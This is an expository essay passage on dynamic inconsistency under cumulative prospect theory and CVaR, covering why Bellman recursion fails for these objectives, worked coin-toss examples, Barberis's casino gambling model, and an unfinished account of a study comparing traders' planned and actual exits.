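# Dynamic inconsistency under cumulative prospect theory and under CVaR

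## What do CPT and CVaR measure, and when is a plan inconsistent?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it works out its best plan at the start, follows it for a while, and then prefers to do something else. Economists first analysed this problem in people who discount the future unevenly, but it also arises in agents that do not discount at all and judge risky prospects by something other than their average outcome. Two such ways of judging risk are cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a psychological model of how people choose between gambles, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. Either can lead an agent to abandon its own best plan, and the standard method of computing a best plan fails for both.

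### Decision processes and the Bellman recursion

The usual model of acting in stages is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the most general form of policy, which may depend on the whole history of states and actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time.

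The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects from start to finish. Transitions are random, so the return is random too, and its probability distribution depends on the policy. Ranking policies therefore requires a way to score distributions, and the usual score is the expected return.

In a two-stage game, an agent tosses a fair coin. Heads pays 10 and ends the game. Tails pays nothing, and the agent then chooses between taking 4 for sure and tossing again for 10 or 0. There are two deterministic policies. Tossing again yields 10 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, an expected return of 7.5. Taking the 4 yields 10 or 4 with equal probability, an expected return of 7. We will return to this example several times and score it in other ways.

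Comparing whole policies is easy here because there are only two. With ten states, ten stages and two actions there are 2^100 deterministic Markov policies. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, avoided the enumeration with what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. One can therefore work backwards. Write V(s) for the best expected return obtainable from state s onwards. Then

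V(s) = the maximum over actions of Σ P(next state | s, action) × [reward + V(next state)].

In the two-stage example, the computation begins at tails. Tossing again there is worth 5 and the sure payment is worth 4, so V(tails) = 5. At the start, V = ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, which agrees with the comparison of whole policies. In the larger problem, the same procedure takes 200 action evaluations.

The recursion works because of the tower property of expectation, which says that the overall average equals the average of the conditional averages. The future after tails affects the overall score only through its conditional average, 5, and raising that average while leaving the other branch alone always raises the score. An agent can therefore decide what to do after tails without knowing what heads would have paid. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision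 Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) points out that most scores that reflect risk lack this property when applied to the whole return. With such scores, the best policy may also have to randomise or depend on the past.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it into its cumulative form (CPT) in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). The CPT value of a gamble depends on a reference point, a value function and a weighting function.

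The reference point separates gains from losses. Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of where people place it, so it is an input to the model, but they showed that it matters. They asked subjects for the amount x that would make an even chance of −$50 or x as attractive as an even chance of −$20 or $50. The median answer was $112, so a $62 larger gain offset a $30 larger loss. They then added $70 to every fixed amount, which turned all the outcomes into gains, and subjects compared an even chance of $20 or x with an even chance of $50 or $120. The median answer was now $149, so raising the larger gain by $29 offset a $30 cut in the smaller one.

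The value function applies to x, the distance from the reference point:

v(x) = x^a for x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for x < 0.

The curvature a lies between 0 and 1, so each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. This makes the agent cautious about likely gains and willing to gamble to avoid likely losses. Loss aversion λ (lambda) is greater than 1, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

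The weighting function w replaces probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman proposed

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with separate values of δ (delta) for gains and for losses. At δ = 1 the function leaves probabilities alone. Below 1 it is steep near impossibility and near certainty and shallow in between. With δ = 0.61, a probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.055, one of 0.5 becomes 0.42, and one of 0.99 becomes 0.91.

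CPT applies w to cumulative probabilities. The decision weight of a gain is w(probability of doing at least this well) minus w(probability of doing strictly better). For a loss, it is w(probability of doing at least this badly) minus w(probability of doing strictly worse). The CPT value is the sum of the values v(x), each multiplied by its decision weight. The 1979 version of the theory applied w to the probability of each outcome separately, and it could rank a gamble above another that was better in every respect.

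Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the definition with a die roll in which the player receives the number shown if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Their median parameter estimates give the following weights and values.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | v(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 |
| −1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 |
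| −3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 |
| −5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 |

The game has an expected return of 0.50 and a CPT value of about −1.44, so a CPT agent would decline it. An outcome's weight depends on its rank among the others, so equally likely outcomes receive very unequal weights, and the best and worst outcomes get the most. The weights need not add up to 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses, and here they add up to about 0.87. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, stresses that the agent knows the true probabilities but gives the outcomes different weights, so the weights are not mistaken beliefs.

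The median estimates are a = 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ = 2.25, and δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Barberis simplifies by using the average δ, 0.65, for both. The estimates come from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The students' median cash equivalent for a 1% chance of $200 was $10, five times its expected value. For a 99% chance of $200, it was $188, which is $10 less than the expected value.

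Later studies have revised the 1992 estimates. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found stronger curvature for gains, equivalent to an exponent a of about 0.67. In a separate meta-analysis of 607 estimates, Brown, Imai and colleagues put mean loss aversion at 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Studies differ widely, and much of the variation in curvature and weighting remains unexplained, so any result that depends on the exact 1992 values is somewhat suspect. The evidence for the general shape of w is stronger. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues give a 99.2% probability that a new study would again find people less than fully sensitive to differences in probability. Their data cover only experiments that state the probabilities. When subjects must learn the probabilities by sampling, many studies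 have found the opposite curvature.

To use CPT in an MDP, one treats the return as the gamble. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write the CPT value of a random return X as

∫ w₊(P(u₊(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w₋(P(u₋(X) > z)) dz,

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. Here u₊ is the value of a gain and u₋ the size of the value of a loss, each zero on the other side of the reference point. This is the same sum of weighted values, in a form that also covers continuous distributions. If w₊ and w₋ leave probabilities unchanged and value is linear with λ = 1 and the reference point at 0, the expression reduces to the expected return.

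### Conditional value at risk

CVaR at level α (alpha) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) built a method around it for choosing portfolios with less risk of high losses. They measured losses rather than returns, so their bad outcomes are at the top of the distribution instead of the bottom.

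Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability 0.1, 20 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.6. The mean is 36. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes consists of the whole 0.1 at 0 and another 0.1 at 20, so CVaR is 10. Raising the top return from 50 to 5,000 would leave CVaR at 10, but lowering the bottom return from 0 to −100 would reduce it to −40. Value at risk, an older measure, is the return at the edge of the worst fraction, and it would stay at 20 in both cases.

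Hau and colleagues give two equivalent formulas, and each underlies a different way of computing policies. One uses a threshold b:

CVaR = the maximum over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α }.

In the example the best threshold is b = 20. The average shortfall below it is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so CVaR is 20 − 2/0.2 = 10. The other formula takes the lowest expected return an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. Here 1/α = 5, so the adversary can raise the probability of 0 from 0.1 to at most 0.5. It puts the remaining 0.5 on 20, and the average is again 10.

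Lepel and Barakat treat CVaR as a special case of the CPT value. For returns that are never negative, with a linear value function and a reference point of 0, the weighting function w(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + α)/α) reproduces CVaR. This function is zero until p exceeds 1 − α, so the best outcomes don't affect the score. Tversky and Kahneman's function instead gives a rare large gain more weight than its probability.

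### Static and nested objectives

A static objective applies a score ρ once, at the start, to the distribution of the whole return. A nested objective applies ρ at each step to the current reward plus the score of what follows. For three rewards, the static objective is ρ(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) and the nested one is ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃))), where each inner ρ uses the probabilities that hold at that step.

Static and nested calculations give the same expected return, by the tower property, but they can differ for CVaR. If an agent tosses a fair coin twice and receives 1 for each head, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of these outcomes, 0 and 1 in equal parts, which gives 0.5. Nested CVaR at the same α starts with the second toss, whose worst half is 0. The first toss plus this 0 also has a worst half of 0, so nested CVaR is 0.

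A nested objective has a Bellman-like recursion by construction. A family of scores is *time consistent* if, whenever two prospects give the same today and one is at least as good from tomorrow on, that one is also at least as good today. Conversely, under mild conditions, time-consistent scores must have the nested form, which generalises the tower property, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026). However, nested scores are typically hard to interpret, according to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025). The same paper notes that the reinforcement-learning literature often uses "dynamic" and "nested" as synonyms, although a dynamic risk measure need not be nested.

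### When a plan is inconsistent

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, on reaching a situation, it prefers an action other than the one its best initial plan prescribed there. This reversal must come from how the agent scores its options at the later point, using the same scoring rule and reference point but the probabilities that now hold. New information alone is not enough, because a plan already specifies what to do after each outcome, such as heads or tails in a coin toss. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) defines dynamic consistency as a property of a system of preferences and time consistency as a property of a policy judged by those preferences, though other work uses the terms more loosely.

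The idea goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz asked whether a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time would keep to that plan if free to reconsider, even if everything turned out as expected. In general they would not, because the weight they give to a date may depend on how far away it is, which changes as time passes. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 may want a different division once 1957 arrives. The exception is discounting at a constant rate, which keeps the relative weight of the two years the same. Strotz deliberately left out risk. Under CPT and CVaR, inconsistency comes from changing probabilities, not from the passage of time itself.

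What an inconsistent agent ends up doing depends on whether it foresees the reversal and whether it can bind itself. An agent that binds itself follows a precommitted policy, carrying out the plan it judged best at the start without revision. Strotz's epigraph gives the example of Odysseus, who asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. An agent that doesn't recognise the inconsistency follows a naive policy, replanning at every step and expecting to keep each new plan, only to break it. An agent that foresees the reversal but cannot commit follows a sophisticated policy, which Strotz called consistent planning, and looks for the best plan among those it will actually follow. Barberis applies the same division to gamblers with CPT preferences.

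In the two-stage example, suppose an agent scores tossing again higher when it plans at the start, but scores taking the sure 4 higher once tails has come up. A precommitted agent tosses again. A naive agent plans to toss again but takes the 4. A sophisticated agent also takes the 4, but knows from the start that it will. If this is the only decision, the naive and sophisticated agents behave identically. They can behave differently if they must first pay to enter the game. The naive agent weighs the entry fee against a plan it will not carry out, while the sophisticated agent weighs it against the 4 it will take, and so may stay out.

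## Why does CPT have no Bellman recursion?

A Bellman recursion solves a problem one step at a time, so it works only if the score of a long gamble can be computed from the scores of its parts. Expected return has this property because probabilities multiply. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/4, whether calculated for both tosses together or as 1/2 × 1/2. CPT weights do not multiply in this way. With δ = 0.65, as in Barberis, the weight w(1/4) is about 0.293, while w(1/2) is about 0.439 and its square is 0.193. A prize for two heads in a row therefore gets about 1.5 times as much weight when the agent judges both tosses at once as when it judges them in turn. For five heads in a row, the two weights are 0.093 and 0.016, nearly a sixfold difference.

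The weight of an event also changes as it gets closer. Before the first toss, five heads in a row have a probability of 1/32 and a weight three times as large. After four heads, a fifth has a probability of 1/2 and a weight below 1/2. *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time* (2020) names this change in the strength of weighting as the key reason for inconsistency in rank-dependent utility, a model that weights cumulative probabilities as CPT does but has no reference point. The same change causes the inconsistency in Barberis's casino model, which the next section covers. Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) add in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* that weighted probabilities have no tower property.

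### The two-stage example under CPT

In the two-stage example, the agent chooses after tails between a sure 4 and another toss for 10 or 0. Suppose it has a linear value function, v(x) = x, a reference point of 0 and δ = 0.65. All the outcomes are then gains, and the agent differs from one that maximises expected return only in its probability weighting.

At the start, a plan to take the 4 guarantees at least 4 and adds another 6 with probability 1/2. Its CPT value is 4 + 6w(1/2) = 6.63. A plan to toss again pays 10 with probability 3/4, which is worth 10w(3/4) = 5.99. The agent therefore plans to take the 4. Once tails has come up, the sure payment is worth 4 and another toss is worth 10w(1/2) = 4.39, so the agent prefers to toss. (The earlier illustration of naive and sophisticated agents assumed a reversal in the opposite direction.)

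If we apply the Bellman recursion anyway, we replace the game after tails with its best score, 4.39. The whole game then becomes an even chance of 10 or 4.39, which is worth 4.39 + 5.61w(1/2) = 6.85. Neither plan has that value when scored from the start, and the recursion selects tossing again, which is the worse of the two plans.

The shape of w explains the reversal. Before the first toss, the possibility of winning the second toss raises the probability of getting 10 from 1/2 to 3/4. The weighting function is shallow over this range, so the win has a weight of only 0.160. Losing the second toss takes up the last quarter of the probability, where w is steep, and has a weight of 0.401. The loss therefore has 2.5 times the weight of the win, although the two are equally likely. After the first toss lands tails, the loss has a weight of 0.561 and the win has a weight of 0.439, so the ratio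 falls to about 1.3.

With these preferences, any sure amount between about 2.86 and 4.39 produces the reversal. Curvature shifts this range but does not eliminate it. At Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for curvature, a = 0.88, the range is about 2.41 to 3.92, so an agent with this curvature would take a sure 4 both times but would change its mind about a sure 3.90.

### The independence axiom

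Even a multiplicative weighting function would not guarantee a Bellman recursion. The function w(p) = p^1.4 is multiplicative, since w(pq) = w(p)w(q), but an agent that uses it in the two-stage example still reverses its plan, in the opposite direction from the earlier reversal. When it plans, it scores tossing again at 6.68 and taking the 4 at 6.27, so it plans to toss again. After tails, it scores another toss at 3.79 and takes the 4.

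Backward induction needs the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers prospect p to prospect q must also prefer a mixture of p and any third prospect r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportions. In the two-stage example, p is the second toss, q is the sure 4, r is the 10 from heads, and the first coin mixes r equally with p or q. A recursion chooses between p and q at tails and then uses the preferred one when evaluating the start. This is valid only if mixing in r cannot change which of them the agent prefers. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes the axiom as an "irrelevance of unrealized alternatives", meaning that once one branch of a mixture has occurred, what could have happened on the other has no bearing on the choice.

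CPT violates the axiom because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all the outcomes, including those on branches that did not occur. Changing only the payment for heads shows this dependence.

| When the agent scores its options | Take 4 | Toss again | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, if heads pays 10 | 6.63 | 5.99 | Take 4 |
| At the start, if heads pays 0 | 1.76 | 2.93 | Toss again |
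| After tails, in either game | 4.00 | 4.39 | Toss again |

If heads pays nothing, a win on the second toss is the only good outcome, and its probability of 1/4 gets the full weight of 0.293. If heads pays 10, a prize is already likely without that win, and its weight is only 0.160. The agent's plan for tails changes when the payment for heads passes about 5.17, even though the agent can no longer receive that payment once the coin lands tails.

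Other scores fail the axiom for similar reasons. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, give the example of an agent that wants to minimize the variance of its final payoff. A fair coin decides which options the agent gets. On heads, it will choose an even chance of 50 or 150. On tails, it chooses between an even chance of 0 or 200 and an even chance of 1,050 or 1,150. Once tails has come up, the agent prefers the larger amounts because they are closer together. At the start, however, it plans to choose 0 or 200, because payoffs above 1,000 on tails would be so far from those on heads that the overall variance would be much larger. Here too, the agent cannot rank the tails options by overall variance without knowing what heads would have paid.

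He and Zhou also point out that all such examples assume that after tails, the agent applies its original scoring rule to what remains, as if heads had never been possible. They trace this assumption to the economist Mark Machina. A later section discusses whether a rational agent should do this.

### How general is the failure?

Even a recursion that keeps the whole probability distribution of future rewards at every state, and uses the CPT score only to choose between actions, cannot find the best policy in every finite-horizon MDP without discounting. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that such a recursion can do so only if the score satisfies independence, and CPT violates independence.

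The score must also pass a translation test, meaning that adding the same amount to every outcome of two prospects must not reverse their ranking. Otherwise the best action would depend on rewards already collected, which the recursion leaves out. Marthe and colleagues showed that the only continuous scores that pass both tests are expected return, the exponential utilities (1/k) log E[exp(kX)], and scores that rank prospects the same way as one of these.

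Kupper and Schachermayer (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*. They showed that, under some technical conditions, any time-consistent score that depends only on the distribution of the final payoff X must have the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some increasing function u. This is a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser would find exactly as good as the gamble. Their result allows many more utility functions than that of Marthe and colleagues because X is the total payoff, including whatever the agent has already received, but it still rules out nonlinear probability weights.

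Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, proved that for risk measures the restriction already holds with two periods. The restriction depends on the assumption that only the final distribution matters, so that two gambles with the same final distribution count as equal even if one resolves early and the other late. They also showed that if the timing may matter, there are many more time-consistent scores, all built backwards from one-step scores. The 6.85 that the Bellman recursion produced in the two-stage example is one of these nested scores. It is a correct value for a nested objective, but the agent's objective was static.

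### Weighting, curvature and return tracking

CPT differs from expected return in both its value function and its probability weights, and the two differences cause different problems. A curved value function alone fails the translation test but still satisfies independence. For example, an agent with no probability weighting and a = 0.5 values a gain at its square root. Offered a sure 4 or an even chance of 10 or 0, it takes the sure 4, which scores 2 against 1.58 for the gamble. If it has already collected 20 and counts its winnings from the start, it prefers the gamble, which scores 4.97 against 4.90 for the sure 4. A recursion over the original states would prescribe the same action in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

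The remedy is return tracking, which adds the accumulated reward z to the state. At the end of the process, set V(s, z) = v(z). Before that, work backwards with

V(s, z) = the maximum over actions of Σ P(next state | s, action) × V(next state, z + reward).

This is an ordinary Bellman recursion on a larger set of states. It works for any expected utility, since the tower property applies to the expectation of v(total return) just as it does to the expected return. Marthe and colleagues credit the idea for general utilities to Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), and note that the extra continuous variable greatly increases the computation required. Exponential utilities don't need the extra variable, because exp(k(z + x)) = exp(kz) exp(kx), so the past multiplies every option's score by the same factor.

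Return tracking does not remove the inconsistency that probability weighting causes. In the two-stage example, tails pays nothing, so the accumulated reward at the moment of choice is 0, both when the agent plans the choice and when it makes it. Adding this reward to the state therefore changes none of the four scores, and the reversal remains.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Even if a recursion tracks both the accumulated reward and the distribution of future rewards, the score must have a property called indifference to mixtures. If one policy scores at least as well as another from every combination of state and accumulated reward, it must also do so when the combination is chosen at random. Every expected utility has this property. For any score without it, there is an MDP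 in which choosing the action that looks best at each step gives a suboptimal policy, even if the agent starts with a correct description of the optimal returns. The two-stage example shows that CPT lacks the property. After the first coin lands, tossing again is better than taking the 4 if the coin shows tails, and just as good if it shows heads, since the choice then never arises. Before the coin lands, however, the plan to toss again scores worse than the plan to take the 4.

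The accumulated reward is still useful to a CPT agent. Lepel and Barakat proved that, when rewards are a fixed function of state and action, every policy that uses the full history can be matched by one that depends only on the state, the time and the accumulated reward. An optimal policy, if one exists, can therefore take this form, but a backward recursion will not find it. Lepel and Barakat also constructed problems with exponential value functions in which no policy based on state and time alone is optimal for a CPT agent. Under expected utility, such value functions require no memory, so the probability weighting must be responsible.

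Much of the behaviour associated with prospect theory is compatible with the Bellman recursion. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) examined 495 configurations of an environment with a catastrophic state, using linear rewards and ordinary Bellman optimality. The optimal value function was S-shaped when the environment tended towards growth, and it was more sensitive to losses than to gains. Near catastrophe, the optimal agent avoided risk in a growing environment and took risks in a declining one, in both cases accepting a lower immediate expected reward. The features that emerged did not include probability weighting.

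### A moving reference point

The definition of dynamic inconsistency given earlier holds the reference point fixed. If the reference point moves, an agent can abandon its plan even without probability weighting. Suppose the earlier agent, which values gains at their square root, knows it will receive 20 before it chooses between the sure 4 and the toss. Measuring gains from its initial wealth, it plans to toss. If its reference point moves up to 20 once the money arrives, it counts only gains beyond the 20 and takes the 4, even though nothing uncertain has happened in the meantime.

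He and Zhou make the same distinction in a general model of control over time, where inconsistency can arise because the objective depends on the agent's current time and state, or because it is nonlinear in an expectation. A shifting reference point is an example of the first cause, and the variance example illustrates the second. CPT can combine a shifting reference point with nonlinear weighting, because the theory does not specify whether the reference point stays fixed.

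With a moving reference point and no probability weighting, the objective at the start is still an expected utility, so return tracking finds the best initial plan. The agent then drops that plan because its objective has changed. With weighting, the recursion fails to find the best initial plan, even for an agent that could commit to it.

### Measuring the inconsistency

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) proposes measuring an agent's inconsistency by the number of rounds of "training" needed to turn its naive policy into the sophisticated one. The agent watches a total that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability in each period, and decides when to stop. It may also randomise between stopping and continuing. In each round of training, the agent observes what it actually does at every later point, takes that behaviour as given,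 and chooses its current action again.

With T periods, at most T − 1 rounds are necessary. No choices follow the last decision, so there is nothing to mispredict and the naive action is already the sophisticated one. The first round corrects the second-to-last decision, and each further round corrects at least one more decision, going backward in time.

Hu and Zhou applied the measure to CPT agents with five periods and λ = 1.5. With a = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the naive agent starts to gamble. After one round, it foresees how it would behave and declines to start, and after two rounds its whole policy is sophisticated. With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, one round is enough, or none if the agent cannot randomise. They conclude that stronger probability weighting worsens the inconsistency.

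That conclusion goes further than the two cases allow, because curvature changes along with δ. It also does not hold in general for the reversal itself. In the two-stage example with a linear value function, where δ can be varied alone, the reversal occurs only when δ is between about 0.57 and 0.81. With weaker weighting, the agent plans to toss again and does so. With stronger weighting, it plans to take the 4 and does so. At δ = 0.5, for example, another toss after tails is worth only 3.54. The reversal therefore requires weighting strong enough to change the initial plan but not strong enough to change the choice after tails.

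The measure also captures only part of the dynamic inconsistency, because it compares naive with sophisticated behaviour, not the initial plan with the agent's later actions. The two-stage example has a single decision, and naive and sophisticated agents make the same choice there, so the measure is zero even when the agent abandons its plan.

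## What does a CPT agent plan in a casino, and what does it do?

Naive and sophisticated CPT agents behave differently over a series of bets, unlike in the two-stage example, and a naive agent can end up doing roughly the opposite of what it planned. Barberis showed this in a 2012 *Management Science* paper that models a gambler in a casino. Other researchers have since compared the model's predictions with what traders and experimental subjects plan and do.

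### The casino

The casino offers a fair bet to win or lose a fixed stake, up to T times. After each round, the agent sees the result and either takes the next bet or leaves for good. Barberis mostly uses T = 5. Only the number of rounds played and the agent's net winnings define its situation, so the game forms a binomial tree in which wins lead up, losses lead down, and a win followed by a loss leads to the same point as a loss followed by a win. With five rounds, the agent may have to decide at 15 points, and a plan specifies whether to stay or leave at each. Plans cannot depend on the order of wins and losses or on a private coin toss, but a later section lifts both restrictions.

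The agent applies CPT to its total winnings when it leaves, and its reference point stays at the wealth it arrived with. Barberis bases this choice on how people talk about casino trips. Friends ask how much you won that evening, and rarely ask about each hand or the past year. Because the reference point doesn't move, any change of mind in the model must come from probability weighting.

A loss-averse agent turns down a single bet of this kind, because the win and the loss get equal weight and the loss counts for more. It would also turn down five such bets if it had to play them all. The casino is attractive because the agent can leave early. By leaving after losses and staying after wins, it converts a series of symmetric bets into something like a lottery ticket, with a likely small loss and an unlikely large gain. Barberis calls this a *loss-exit* plan, because the agent expects to spend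 less time in the casino if it leaves with a loss than if it leaves with a gain. A *gain-exit* plan is the reverse.

### Two rounds by hand

With T = 2 the model has an exact solution. Measure winnings in units of the stake. Under a loss-exit plan, the agent leaves if it loses the first bet and plays again if it wins, so it ends with 2 with probability 1/4, 0 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/2. The CPT value of this plan is 2^a w(1/4) − λw(1/2), which is positive if

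K = 2^a w(1/4) / w(1/2) > λ.

Suppose this condition holds and a naive agent enters. If it wins the first bet, it can leave with 1 or play for an even chance of 2 or 0, which is worth 2^a w(1/2). This is less than 1, since 2^a is below 2 and w(1/2) is below 1/2, so the agent leaves, although it had planned to play. If it loses the first bet, it can leave with −1, worth −λ, or play for an even chance of 0 or −2, worth −λ2^a w(1/2). The gamble's value is closer to zero, so the agent plays, although it had planned to leave.

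A sophisticated agent that cannot commit foresees this. It knows that entering will yield 1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and −2 with probability 1/4, so it enters only if K is below 1/λ.

Few agents would enter a casino this short. At the median estimates, K is about 1.23, far below the λ of 2.25. The largest prize possible in two rounds is too small to offset loss aversion.

### After four wins

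In the five-round game, suppose an agent plans to leave if it loses the first bet or if its winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise to play to the end. After four straight wins, it could leave with 4 or play the last round and end with 5 or 3. It gets at least 3 either way, so the choice is between an increase from 3 to 4, which takes four wins, and an increase from 3 to 5, which takes five. At a = 0.88, the smaller increase is worth about 0.51 times as much as the larger one, so the agent prefers to play if the weight on five wins is more than 0.51 times the weight on four.

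Before the first bet, five wins have a probability of 1/32 and a weight of 0.093 (again with δ = 0.65), and four wins have a probability of 1/16 and a weight of 0.138. The ratio of the weights is 0.67, so the agent plans to keep playing after four wins. Once it has won four times, those wins are certain and have a weight of 1, while a fifth has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 0.439. The ratio is now 0.44, so the agent leaves. Barberis found that the agent initially plans to keep playing after four wins for almost all parameter values, and proved that it leaves at that point whenever a and δ are between 0 and 1.

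After four losses, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. The agent can leave with −4 or play for −5 or −3. At the start, a fifth loss is unlikely but gets three times its proper weight, so the agent plans to leave after four. Once the agent has lost four times, a fifth loss has an even chance and gets less than its proper weight, so the agent plays. Loss aversion does not affect this choice, because every outcome is a loss and λ multiplies them all.

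### Five rounds and 8,000 agents

Because backward induction cannot find the best initial plan, Barberis computed the CPT value of every plan and chose the one with the highest. He did this for 8,000 parameter combinations, using 20 evenly spaced values each of a (0 to 1), δ (0.3 to 1) and λ (1 to 4).

The agent enters, for example, when a = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5. A single bet has a CPT value of −0.18 for this agent. The loss-exit plan described above pays 5 with probability 1/32, 3 with probability 3/32, 1 with probability 2/32 and 0 with probability 10/32, and it loses 1 with probability 1/2. Its expected return is zero, like that of every plan in this casino, but its CPT value is 0.34. About 70% of the value on the gain side comes from the 1-in-32 chance of winning all five bets.

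Once inside, the naive version of this agent gambles for as long as it can when it is losing, although it had planned to stop as soon as it fell behind. When it is winning, it stops after accumulating some gains, although it had planned to continue. Its behaviour conflicts with its plan at every point where it is losing, but at only a few where it is winning.

| Agent | Combinations for which it enters | Plan on entering | Behaviour inside |
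|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1,813 | Loss-exit for 1,021, gain-exit for 792 | As planned |
| Naive | 1,813 | The same | Gain-exit for all 1,813 |
| Sophisticated, no commitment | 753 | Gain-exit | As planned |

Naive and precommitted agents enter the casino in the same cases because both expect to carry out their initial plan. The sophisticated agent knows it would keep gambling after losses and stop after small gains. This behaviour produces frequent small gains and an occasional large loss, which the agent overweights, so it usually doesn't enter.

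The 792 gain-exit plans belong to agents with low a and λ or with δ close to 1. If a is very low, a large loss hurts only slightly more than a small one, so the agent may accept a small risk of a large loss in return for a good chance of a small gain. Some of these agents enter even without probability weighting, for instance at a = 0.5, δ = 1 and λ = 1.2. Once inside, they follow their plans fairly closely.

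The grid gives a = 0 the same weight as values near the experimental estimates, so 1,813 out of 8,000 combinations does not mean that 23% of people would gamble. All 753 combinations for which the sophisticated agent enters are far from Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates.

### How long must the casino stay open?

At the median estimates, the agent stays out of the five-round casino. More rounds allow larger prizes, and an agent willing to enter a short casino will also enter a longer one because the same plan is still available. Barberis derived a formula for the value of the loss-exit plan described above for any number of rounds T. At the median estimates, this value first becomes positive at T = 26, so 26 rounds are enough to attract the agent, though some other plan might attract the agent with fewer rounds.

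The number is sensitive to the estimates. With the values of a and λ from the later meta-analyses and δ still at 0.65, the same plan has a negative value at both 26 and 1,000 rounds. The lower loss aversion makes entry more attractive, but the stronger curvature makes a large win worth less.

Barberis reports similar patterns when the odds are slightly unfavourable, with a 0.46 chance of winning. A naive agent then usually stays longer than a precommitted one and so loses more on average. Barberis also removed the closing time, set the chance of winning at 0.45 and required the agent to leave after losing 100 stakes. With a = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, the agent plans to leave when it is 7 stakes ahead or 1 behind. But it carries on after losing one stake, and while behind it leaves only if it reaches the 100-stake limit. Continuous-time models, which the next section covers, produce even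 more extreme behaviour.

The model also gives a possible explanation of how casinos compete with lotteries, which sell unlikely large prizes more directly. In an example with equal numbers of the three types of agent, sophisticated agents without commitment buy lottery tickets, and the other two types go to the casino, which offers slightly better odds. The casino takes bets of 10 and spends 2 to serve each customer. A precommitted agent loses only 1.43 on average, so the casino makes a loss on it. A naive agent expects to lose the same 1.43 but loses 2.57 on average, and the casino's profit on naive agents covers its loss on precommitted ones.

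Barberis suggests that some gamblers try to bind themselves to their plan, for example by bringing little cash and leaving their bank card at home. This only helps them stop when they are losing. A device that keeps them playing when they are winning is harder to find, but casinos have their own reasons to keep winners at the table, which may explain why some give free meals and rooms to people who are ahead.

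### Traders who must file a plan

Barberis predicted that gamblers surveyed on arrival would leave earlier than planned when winning and later than planned when losing. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, using records from an online brokerage and a series of experiments. Their article of the same title in the *American Economic Review* (2025) reports the same main findings.

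The 2023 working paper uses brokerage data on 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of them were betting on exchange rates with borrowed money, and half of the positions lasted less than four hours. The brokerage required traders to set a gain limit and a loss limit when they opened a position, and the position would close automatically at either limit. Traders could later move either limit or close the position by hand, so the researchers could compare each trader's initial plan with what the trader then did. They classified a plan as loss-exit if the loss limit was closer to the opening price than the gain limit, and as gain-exit if the gain limit was closer.

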